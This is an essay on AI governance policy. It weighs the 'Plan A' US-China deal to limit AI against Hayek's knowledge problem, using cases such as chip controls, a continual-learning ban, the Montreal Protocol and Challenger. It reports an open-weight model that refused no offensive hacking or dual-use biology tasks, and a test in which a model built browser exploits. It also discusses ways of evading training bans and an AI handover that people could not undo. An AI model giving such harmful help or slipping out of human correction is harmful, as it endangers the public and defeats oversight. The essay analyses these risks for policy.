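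Plan A calls permits the most libertarian way to limit computing power and robots. Officials would choose the total, and hospitals, film studios and laboratories would bid against one another for permits. The price would reflect what all the bidders know about the value of computing, but not how dangerous each use is. Tradable permits worked for acid rain partly because a tonne of sulphur dioxide does roughly similar damage whichever power station emits it. A thousand chips answering customers' questions are much less dangerous than the same chips training a system nobody can control, yet both uses would need the same number of permits. To charge more for the second use, officials would have to know what each data centre was doing, which is much of the knowledge that permits were meant to make unnecessary.

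A direct ban spares officials from working out the right price, and it can apply before anyone has caused harm. It also changes the race most directly, since a company that obeys doesn't fall behind if its rivals must obey too. Officials still need to recognise the forbidden activity, and how hard that is depends on the activity. Inspectors can find huge training runs, at least for now. A ban on a research method is harder to enforce, because researchers can rename the method, split it into harmless-looking parts or discover a version that nobody thought to forbid.

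## How much must a planner know to prevent a catastrophe?

Proponents of planning answer Hayek's knowledge problem by pointing to direct bans. They argue that the problem is about running an economy, and that officials trying to stop one disaster need to know only how that disaster comes about. If this is right, planners can accept everything Hayek wrote about scattered knowledge and still forbid anyone to train a superintelligence.

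### What Hayek and Popper allowed

Hayek gave proponents some support in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which came out a year before his essay on knowledge. He thought a government could prohibit certain poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, limit working hours, and impose sanitary rules without damaging competition. He judged each rule only by whether it did society more good than harm. He also accepted that prices fail when damage falls on outsiders, as with factory smoke, and that some other kind of regulation then has to replace them.

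Hayek objected to officials directing how particular people use particular things. He wanted governments to fix rules and announce them beforehand, so that people could foresee how officials would use their powers and plan accordingly. A law against arsenic in food meets this standard. A baker who obeys it still decides everything else about the bread, and the inspector doesn't have to decide how much bread the town should eat.

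*The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* applies this distinction to a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its safety restrictions and allow military use of its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. The essay argues that officials should not have overruled a technical judgement by engineers who knew how the models fail, but that nothing in Hayek counts against a general law prohibiting especially dangerous uses of AI.

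The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar position in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineers, who start with a blueprint for an ideal society, with piecemeal engineers, who find and fight the worst evils. People agree that hunger is bad much more easily than they agree on what a good society looks like, and a failed reform of one institution does limited damage. By this standard, a ban on one dangerous activity is acceptable, but a fourteen-year route to a world run partly by AI looks rather utopian.

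Both precedents are weaker than they seem, because they mostly concern harms that had already occurred. Popper was mostly thinking of evils that people were already suffering, so a reformer could count the unemployed before and after a reform. Governments learned about poisons from the deaths those poisons caused. When Britain's Arsenic Act of 1851 made shopkeepers record their buyers and colour the powder with soot or indigo, everybody already knew what arsenic did. Planners who want to ban something that has never harmed anyone need another source of knowledge.

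### What a preventer still has to find out

Before it bans anything, a government needs at least rough answers on four points:

1. What causes the harm. If officials ban the wrong thing, the danger remains.
2. Where the danger begins. Nearly everything is harmless in a small enough amount.
3. Who could cause it. Inspectors can visit ten factories but not ten million kitchens.
4. What the ban would cost, including the useful things that people would otherwise have invented.

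Krier's exception for "a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity" does well on this list. Biologists know a lot about which pathogens are dangerous and how they spread. An attacker needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at several points that don't involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such interventions in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in existing controls.

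The exception may be hard to keep narrow, though. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anybody can download. The model refused none of the tasks it was given, which included offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't enforce any safeguard.

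Suppose such a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and DNA suppliers still screen orders badly. A government that takes Krier's exception seriously could accept the danger until screening improves, or it could control which models companies publish. Both policies are about biosecurity, but only the second interferes much with the AI industry. So identifying a disaster to prevent doesn't settle how much a government has to control.

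### A ban on large training runs

Suppose governments outlaw any training run above a certain size unless the company has a licence. This is probably the planners' most favourable case.

Planners know least about the cause of a catastrophe, since nobody can describe in detail how a superintelligence would escape control. But if the danger requires great capability, and great capability requires enormous computing power, planners can act without those details. Ports quarantined ships long before anyone knew about germs, though quarantine was a nuisance and often failed when officials misunderstood how a disease spread.

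Regulators could easily write a danger threshold into law, but they would struggle to justify where they set it. They could require a licence for training runs that use more than a certain number of calculations, and chips could be built to report that number or even block unlicensed runs. The think tank IFP calls computing power an important but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Regulators would therefore have to set the limit cautiously and revise it as methods improved.

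Planners know much more about who could break the law. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), Scott Alexander notes that a leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops don't contain one. He compares Plan A's registers and inspections with American controls on Xanax, which also cover factories, buyers and security. He expects chips to be easier to control than Xanax, since they come from fewer factories with bigger owners.

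The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, so two governments could oversee roughly four fifths of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify many international AI agreements without speculative new technology.

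Someone might try to evade the ban by linking many ordinary devices, but slow connections and small memories would waste most of their computing power. Alexander says the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips in different places, not ordinary devices. He thinks matching a leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist.

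These figures will not hold for ever. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. A decentralised run at 0.1% of today's leading scale is a thousand times too small to match today's best models, but it would catch up with them in a little over six years without one extra chip:

3^6.3 ≈ 1,000

The threefold rate is only an assumption, and Plan A is meant to slow such progress. The systems planners fear most are also well beyond today's best. Still, the deal has to last longer than six years.

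Production of consumer hardware is growing too. If it seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, the planners suggest that governments might cap it with tradable permits, or that manufacturers might redesign phone and laptop chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI makes the economy grow explosively. A rule that first applies to a handful of chip factories could therefore extend to every phone maker within about a decade.

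Alexander guesses that the direct cost of Plan A would be a few per cent on the price of AI chips, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year anyway. He also tried to rank the chip industry among American industries by how annoying its regulation is. He first estimated that Plan A would move it from the 40th percentile to the 75th. A chip expert's estimate was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. He settled on roughly 50th to 95th.

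The estimates differ a lot, and they cover only paperwork and inspections. The larger loss from a ban is whatever the models that never get built would have done for medicine, science or anything else, and planners know no more about that than other people do. How much benefit people should give up depends on how likely extinction is, even if planners are right that no benefit is worth extinction.

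Even so, officials could enforce this ban with a register of chips, a numerical limit and some inspectors, without knowing what any customer wants from AI. The planners' reply to Hayek therefore works fairly well here.

### Banning a method before anyone knows what it does

Plan A includes a much harder case. Today's models do most of their learning before release, then stay the same until the company retrains them. Researchers want models to keep learning on the job, which they call continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this ability is a large part of what makes human workers valuable. When the article appeared in March 2026, experimental systems with this ability were still far from commercial scale. Networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and this problem may be worse in larger language models.

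In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 with a method that could let models pick up new abilities after release. Research is public, so companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice. The method would be hugely valuable, but regulators approve a model by studying it before release, and their approval would mean little if its abilities then changed. A secret project could use the method too. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi Jinping finally agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too, and regulators have to work out the details.

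The worry about testing is serious, and people outside the project share it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that does not change. But this shows only that continual learning would undermine today's tests. Harm would follow if companies released such models before anyone found a way to test them, so regulators would have to predict progress in both continual learning and methods of testing it, one of which had barely begun.

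The regulators would also struggle to define what they were banning. A model retrained every night on the day's conversations learns on the job in some sense, and so does an assistant that writes notes to itself and reads them the next morning, as some products already do. A narrow definition would be easy for companies to avoid, and a broad one might outlaw ordinary software updates. In 2031, the regulators would be writing this definition with one company's early results as their only example.

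Counting chips would not help much in finding offenders. By the time the two presidents speak, everyone who follows AI research has heard of the results, including anyone running a secret project. The planners worry about leaked algorithms, yet their publication rule makes the results known before regulators have decided anything. A successful ban would also prevent people from ever learning what they had given up.

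*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar stations can detect missiles in flight. With AI, the corresponding signal would be a consensus among a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". In the scenario, countries ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A country's bargaining power doesn't show how well it understands continual learning, though this weighting may be how international politics works.

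*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would set only "a low floor" by banning the most obviously dangerous practices. But the danger in its own example is not obvious, since the regulators of one of the two leading countries see no problem with the practice.

Their better argument is that a government can lift a mistaken ban, while nobody can take back a dangerous discovery. That is a good reason to ban a method when in doubt, but regulators will be in doubt about nearly every new algorithm, so the same reasoning would justify banning most of them.

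Yudkowsky and Soares accept roughly that conclusion. If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, argues for outlawing the publication of clever new AI algorithms in general. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain before AI can build smarter AI, and the site suggests it could be one or five. According to the site, a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and the police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

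A broad ban like this requires less knowledge of the danger, because officials don't have to tell harmful algorithms from harmless ones, but it also deprives people of all the harmless ones. Plan A would instead require companies to publish what Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid anyone to publish. Both groups want to prevent the same catastrophe, and at least one of them is wrong about whether publication makes it more likely.

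### Uranium, chips and copies

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce even the simpler bans for long. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

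Planners would answer that AI chips are the bottleneck, and they are probably right about training the largest models, at least for now. But a given AI ability needs less computing power every year, whereas a nuclear bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago. Anyone can also copy a finished model for almost nothing, while each new bomb needs its own uranium. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading AI within a year. Control over chips is therefore strongest before a company has trained a dangerous model, and much weaker once somebody has published one.

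Kapoor and Narayanan expect the controls to widen for this reason. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps also the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. The planners have answered that question for open-weight models. From 2030, the US and China would no longer let companies train new ones, but nobody would search home computers for old ones. Alexander calls this "a genuine cost to freedom". The plan sets a clear limit, but it also restricts open-weight models, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

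Officials can badly misjudge the harm of restricting a technology, as they did with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It also proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology.

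Kapoor and Narayanan's last objection is that a single discovery that made training cheap could suddenly make the controls ineffective. If governments had relied on the controls and neglected resilience, the damage would be greater than if the same abilities had spread gradually. But governments could limit training and also strengthen hospitals and power grids, so the objection is mainly a warning against relying on limits alone.

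### How far open models are behind

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the leading ones. Later measurements mostly agree with them.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026.

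Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that they trailed by six to seven months and that GLM-5.3 was the best of them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had measured a somewhat smaller gap in July with two earlier models. It had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

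| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

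These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the leading companies' real advantage may be larger, as Raschka notes.

The figures support Kapoor and Narayanan on misuse. A model half a year behind the best can already do serious damage. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to develop attacks on the flaws they addressed. The attacks worked on six versions and cost about $1,000 each. Restricting only the most advanced models would have given defenders some extra months, which is useful but a weak long-term policy.

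Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks began to materialise with October's wave of serious vulnerabilities. But he also took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

The figures are less informative about a ban on large training runs, because they all come from a world without one. Open-weight models are also trained in large data centres. Alexander says recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, so a limit on every large data centre would also cover their makers. If the limit applied only to American companies with closed models, the best Chinese open model would catch up in about three months and could then overtake them. This short gap is a strong argument against a partial ban, and planners can cite it to explain why they want China in the deal.

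### Where prevention becomes direction

Hayek's poison inspector only has to recognise a forbidden act. A government starts directing the economy when its officials must decide how much of a useful thing people should have, who should get it or what it should be used for. Some parts of Plan A don't require officials to make such decisions, but others clearly do.

| Part of Plan A | What officials have to decide | Prevention or direction |
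|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and inspecting data centres | Whether someone is hiding chips | Prevention |
| Stopping training while the monitoring equipment is built | Whether anyone is training a large model | Prevention |
| Approving more capable models | Whether a developer has shown that a model is safe | In between, like approving a drug |
| Banning a research method | Whether the method will turn out dangerous, and whether it is worth losing | Mostly direction, unless the danger is plain |
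| Favouring larger training runs over better algorithms | What kind of progress companies should pursue | Direction |
| Limiting computing power and robots, and dividing them among countries | How much the world may have, and who gets it | Direction |

Officials would make other choices of the last kind. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* reports that the Consortium wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research, which amounts to deciding what a product may do well. The plan also limits how much computing can be private. Consumers could use the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips under a firm rule that companies keep no record of their conversations. Without any such protection, the limit is the equivalent of 100 billion chips, a million times as much.

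The planners don't regard all of this as essential. In reply to that criticism, one of them wrote that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. Another said it would also work without full research transparency. Dropping these parts would require less of regulators but make the plan less able to prevent secret projects and hidden loyalties.

The limits on robots and economic growth are harder to drop, because the planners adopted them to prevent a disaster too, in which one country outgrows its rival and overpowers it. This danger is specific, but it comes from economic growth, to which every factory, mine and data centre in the country contributes. An engineered pandemic has a few causes that officials can list, and an uncontrolled superintelligence may still have one main cause that they can count. To keep two economies in balance, officials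 would have to judge how fast each should grow and what its robots are worth in different uses. Hayek thought no central office could collect that knowledge.

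## Can a plan learn as it goes?

A central office that can't collect the knowledge it needs might still do well if it corrected its mistakes quickly. Planners say that critics such as Krier attack a fixed blueprint, while their plans are designed to change as evidence comes in. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the plan "extremely iterative". If that is right, the knowledge-problem argument rests on a false premise, that planners can learn little once they have fixed their main measures.

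Anyone can change their mind about a plan. The authors of an adaptive plan also work out beforehand how they will do it. Such a plan has five parts:

1. Indicators, which people watch to see whether the plan still suits the conditions.
2. Triggers, the readings at which somebody has to act.
3. Prepared responses, so that nobody has to invent one in a hurry.
4. Someone entitled to revise the plan, by a known procedure.
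5. A way out, in case the whole approach turns out to be wrong.

Lindblom's officials also revise their policies, but they decide what to do after a problem appears. Adaptive planners try to make some of those decisions earlier, while they have time and before anyone knows who will lose from them.

### The Thames flood plan

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for writing such plans in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta as their example. Planners first work out the conditions under which each possible measure would no longer be enough. A dyke might be enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, whether that takes 40 years or 90. They then draw a map, like a metro map, of which measures can follow which, and try not to start with one that rules out the others.

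Britain's Environment Agency had already planned London's flood defences in much this way. Its Thames Estuary plan of 2012 runs to 2100 and assumes the sea will rise by about 90 cm, but includes options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres, including a new barrier. Officials track ten indicators, such as the sea level, the state of the river walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. They check these every five years and review the whole plan every ten. After the first full review, the agency moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

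A trigger has to allow for the time the response takes. Suppose the sea rises 8 mm a year and a new barrier takes 25 years to design and build. The sea will rise 20 cm during the work, so officials must decide to build while it is still at least 20 cm below the old barrier's limit.

AI needs much earlier triggers because its abilities grow by doubling. If the danger begins at a time horizon of T, the response takes L months and time horizons double every D months, then the trigger has to be no higher than:

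T / 2^(L/D)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a response that takes a year has to start when AI is at a tenth of the dangerous level. Few people would find the evidence convincing that early. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to a year, governments could wait until AI was at half that level. This gives the planners a good reason to say that a slowdown would help people learn, and the same reason supports almost any kind of regulation that slows AI down. But nobody knows the dangerous level, T, the way London's engineers know the height of their walls.

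### A treaty that tightened its own limits

The Montreal Protocol shows that rival governments can agree to an adaptive plan. The original 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s. It also required expert panels to reassess the science at least every four years. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

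They could act this fast because the treaty lets members tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers through an adjustment, which binds every member within months. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members try to reach consensus on an adjustment first, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority is enough. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. A country that can't accept an adjustment may leave the treaty with a year's notice.

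The protocol therefore has all five parts, and it still binds its members. But its conditions were easier than those for AI, partly because chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. The voting rule also needs many members. In a deal that depends on the US and China, each country would in practice have a veto on anything that mattered.

### Promises to look again

Few governments have managed this in domestic policy. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that revised their own rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They counted a programme only if an agency had committed beforehand to re-examine a rule from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for doing so. Five of the 32 initiatives qualified.

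More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier test, which required that someone had carried out the initiative and substantially changed a rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects and changed nothing. The highway safety agency published a series of reports on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule. Four presidents, from Carter to Clinton, ordered agencies to reconsider their old regulations, with little result.

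The share among ordinary rules is probably lower than five in 32, because the search started from initiatives that were supposed to involve review. The search was informal, though, and could have missed good programmes.

The five successes included aircraft safety and drug safety, where mistakes kill people. The most developed was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air pollution. Every five years, outside scientists are supposed to check a new summary of the evidence on each main pollutant, and other officials then decide whether to change the limit. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. The agency began by regulating visible black smoke. It switched to particles under 10 micrometres across when studies linked smaller particles to illness, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Some of the programme's other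 limits became looser.

The agency often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after someone sued and a court ordered it to. The programme kept learning partly because outsiders could force it to, whereas no court could force the US and China to do the same.

Interest has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered the approach for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

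### Ten years instead of a few months

In their answer to Krier, the project's members quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". They expect events to depart from Plan A, as they did from the plan for the Normandy landings, but they think nobody could have coordinated the landings without a plan. They also argue that muddling through is most likely to succeed under Plan A, because people would spend "ten years muddling and figuring safety out on the fly" instead of a few months, and governments could try different kinds of regulation. Outside researchers would see the evidence too. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

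Ten years is a little generous, because the planners themselves estimate a 48% chance that the deal will have collapsed or become seriously impaired by then. If the risk is the same every year, the deal would work properly for about 7.3 of the ten years on average, which is still many times longer than a few months.

How much people could learn in that time depends on how long each trial takes. A laboratory that needed six months to train a model, study it and publish the results could do this 20 times in ten years. A regulator that reviewed its rules every five years would do so twice if it kept to its schedule. Ten years therefore allows many rounds of alignment research but few chances to find out which regulations work.

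Plan A's timing is flexible, which supports the planners. Companies resume training in January 2030 in the scenario, but *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, says this date "isn't loadbearing". If governments doubted that they could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, they could stay paused until they were confident. The ceiling on capability also changes, and the handover waits until people are, in Alexander's words, "very certain" that the AI systems are aligned. In the quarrel over continual learning, governments respond to a discovery that nobody had listed beforehand.

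The plan is much weaker on who decides, and on when they have to.

| Part of an adaptive plan | What Plan A has | What its authors or critics still want settled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Chip counts, monitored data centres, published research and developers' safety arguments | Whether anyone can tell early on that weights are safe from theft |
| Triggers | Confidence before training resumes, a stop at the level of top experts and near certainty before the handover | How confident governments must be, and what counts as evidence |
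| Prepared responses | Banning a method, holding the ceiling, extending the pause and destroying chips | What a country can do when talks fail, short of destroying chips |
| Someone entitled to revise | National regulators and, in a serious dispute, the two presidents | How countries decide when they disagree |
| A way out | A longer pause, or a switch to Plan S | How a country can leave peacefully |

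The project's members also say they lack a concrete standard for how persuasive an AI system may be and a natural unit for a limit on robots, and they want better proposals for the regulator's design. Leaving these questions open doesn't by itself make a plan ready to learn about them. If nobody has settled who may change the limit on robots, for example, new evidence about robots may just start another argument.

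*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes risk thresholds at which work must halt, checkpoints that developers pass only by showing that their system is safe, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff can start. But it describes a single project with one board in charge, so it doesn't have to say what happens when two governments interpret the same evidence differently.

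The planners have also thought more about bad news than good. *A short summary of AI 2040* praises Plan A but calls for more detail on what happens if AI improves more slowly than expected. In that case, governments would have taken on the plan's burdens for a danger that was still far off. An adaptive plan would specify what evidence should lead them to relax the limits.

A commenter on the reply to Krier pointed out that compulsory transparency might give policymakers more room to experiment later, but is itself "a very big upfront change". Krier could fairly object that it commits to too much in advance. One of the plan's authors answered that publishing everything is best but not essential, and that weaker rules would also fit the plan. This makes the plan more flexible, but the claim that everyone would learn from ten years of experiments holds only if people outside the companies can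 see the results.

Even good evidence may not change what officials do. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* examines the planners' own appendix on how the plan could fail. It finds that the monitoring works in those scenarios, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or approve a risky system because they want to believe in their own success. The highway agency with its unused reports had a mild form of the same problem.

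### Whether to remove the dates

Ngo advised the planners to delete every date that falls after the start of the deal. He thought the pace should depend on things nobody can forecast, such as progress in alignment research and what citizens vote for. He feared that with 2040 in the title, most people would hear only that the plan recommends handing power to AI by that year. He would prefer a far slower handover himself.

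Mowshowitz replies that nobody can tell this kind of story properly without dates. He says that if the planners had left them out, critics would have complained about that first. Both men can be right, because a story and a treaty have different purposes. Alexander says the rapid move to superintelligence after the 2040 handover is there for narrative flow. A treaty could replace that date with a condition.

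Conditions also have a drawback, because a government can argue indefinitely about whether anyone has met them. The Montreal Protocol did well with firm dates because its members had a procedure for changing them. Plan A's dates would do less harm if the plan had a similar procedure.

### When two governments disagree

In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the writer 1a3orn's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for the countries to decide what to allow. The plan covers in detail how each country could check on the other and destroy the other's chips. But in the dispute over continual learning, the presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. 1a3orn thinks agreements are supposed to prevent this. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results than raw power would.

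Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the planners had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one. Even without one, he argued, transparency and countries' ability to threaten each other's chips would be a big improvement on the present, when countries also handle problems case by case but can see much less.

1a3orn replied that the missing structure would stop governments from signing. An official in Washington or Beijing would weigh a vague danger from AI against the definite danger that their greatest rival could cripple their economy. They would want to know what happens between a disagreement and the destruction of the data centres. 1a3orn also suspects that the gap is no accident, because any tiebreaker that suited the US would tend not to suit China.

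Kokotajlo is probably right that two governments with good information would bargain better than two without it. But his answer assumes they have already joined, and 1a3orn's second point is about why they might not join. The original voting rule of the Montreal Protocol suggests a partial remedy. It gave the large consumers extra weight, as Plan A's "bargaining clout" would, but it stated the weights in advance, so no country had to threaten anyone to establish them.

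### What governments could not easily undo

Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as spending a decade "keeping the whole thing reversible". That fairly describes the ceiling on capability, but other parts of the plan would be much harder to reverse.

Inspection powers are hard to undo. Even if governments repealed the law that created them, the monitoring equipment would still be in the data centres, and officials would be used to having it. It would be easier to drop the promise that companies keep no record of some private conversations, and 1a3orn expects governments to do so. Kokotajlo accepted that the US and China could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, though he thinks the other plans carry the same risk. Flexibility is a danger here because two governments that can easily revise their deal can also revise it at their citizens' expense.

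Each side's power to destroy the other's computing capacity would be even harder to give up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips in Mongolia would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips in Canada would need the same from the US. 1a3orn points out that a government might disable its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. China might do so if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that a country afraid of losing its data centres might strike first or react to a false alarm.

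The chips that pile up during the deal make leaving it more dangerous. The planners estimate that a tenfold cut in computing power would make runaway AI progress about six times slower. If the same ratio holds in the other direction, a collapse that left the world with ten times as many chips could compress a year of such progress into two months. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, gives this risk less weight. It argues that the danger depends more on how well people understand alignment when the race resumes than on how fast the race then goes, and that they would understand it better by then.

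The handover is the hardest step to undo. Governments could postpone it for as long as they liked, so an adaptive plan is useful until it happens. Afterwards, according to Mowshowitz, people would have no leverage over the AI systems, and their cooperation would no longer matter. People could still notice a mistake, but only the AI systems could correct it.

### Loose enough to learn, firm enough to bind

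The easier a plan is to revise, the better it can incorporate what people learn, but the less reason anyone has to make sacrifices for it. China would be foolish to move its data centres to Canada if the US could rewrite the terms a year later. AI companies' revised safety commitments show the same problem, since a promise does little to restrain a company that can change it alone. But a deal that neither side could rewrite would preserve any mistakes made in drafting it in 2029.

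The Montreal Protocol eased this dilemma by making some of its rules easier to change than others. An AI treaty could do the same. After a regular review by independent scientists, the ceiling on capability would change by a quick procedure, while limits on surveillance would change only if each country's legislature agreed. A ban on a research method could expire after a year or two unless both governments renewed it, so a mistaken ban wouldn't last merely because nobody wanted to reopen the argument.

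The treaty would also need responses milder than destruction. One might be for a government to pause the chips for a week by withholding their "continue" messages. A country that wanted to leave could give notice, as under the Montreal Protocol, but the limits would have to stay in force until the notice period ended. Otherwise, at the rate METR currently measures, time horizons would grow tenfold during a year's notice.

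Starting small would also help, because governments would learn whether the procedures worked before much depended on them. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* recommends narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back, with outsiders to settle disputes. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement than Plan A, but they also set out stages that build up to it. *Plan A by AI 2040* would postpone the limit on robots until a year or two after the main deal, because China would want to base it on the number of robots each country already has and the US would not. But starting small takes time, and if superintelligence could arrive in 2030, governments that begin with small steps in 2029 may not reach the important ones.

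The US and China would each still have a veto. A treaty can only set a default for when they fail to agree, such as leaving the ceiling where it is. Under that default, whichever country gained more from delay could block every increase, and the other would know this before it signed.

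## Who should have to prove their case?

A treaty that keeps the ceiling on AI in place whenever two governments disagree puts the burden of proof on the one that wants more capable AI. The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is not decisive, which matters a lot here because the evidence about superintelligence may stay indecisive until somebody builds it. Planners think that companies should have to show that a superintelligence would be safe, while decentralists think that anyone who wants to stop the companies should have to show that it would be unsafe.

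People who argue about this tend to run three questions together:

1. Who has to produce the evidence?
2. How strong must it be?
3. What happens if it is inconclusive?

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to produce evidence that convinces the jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free if the jury is unsure. With a new medicine, the manufacturer has to run the trials, and the medicine stays off the market until a regulator is satisfied. But the side that has to produce the evidence doesn't have to lose when the evidence is inconclusive. A government could make AI companies do all the testing and still allow every release unless the results were alarming. So someone who says that companies "should have to prove their systems are safe" may be asking for a lot or for fairly little.

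### A launch that engineers had to prove unsafe

The day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch in January 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, thought launching was too dangerous because the cold could make the rockets' seals fail. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected angrily and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle launched, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. The engineers' evidence had been worrying but not conclusive, so the decision depended on who had to prove their case. Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when a preflight review normally required proof that it was safe.

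The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses this case to argue that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He takes a related point from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Doctors in an emergency room accept many false alarms because they don't want to miss a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because they don't want to convict the innocent. If missing a real danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, people should act once its probability is above:

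1 / (k + 1)

The threshold for testing is 2% for a doctor who considers a missed heart attack 49 times as bad as a needless set of tests. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That makes k a tenth and the threshold for conviction about 91%.

Price thinks the acceptable risk from AI should be very low. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, though the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. He concludes that anyone who wants to set such fears aside needs an extremely strong case. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing them in a 2023 editorial,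 because its editors had no body of expertise to match that of the worried scientists.

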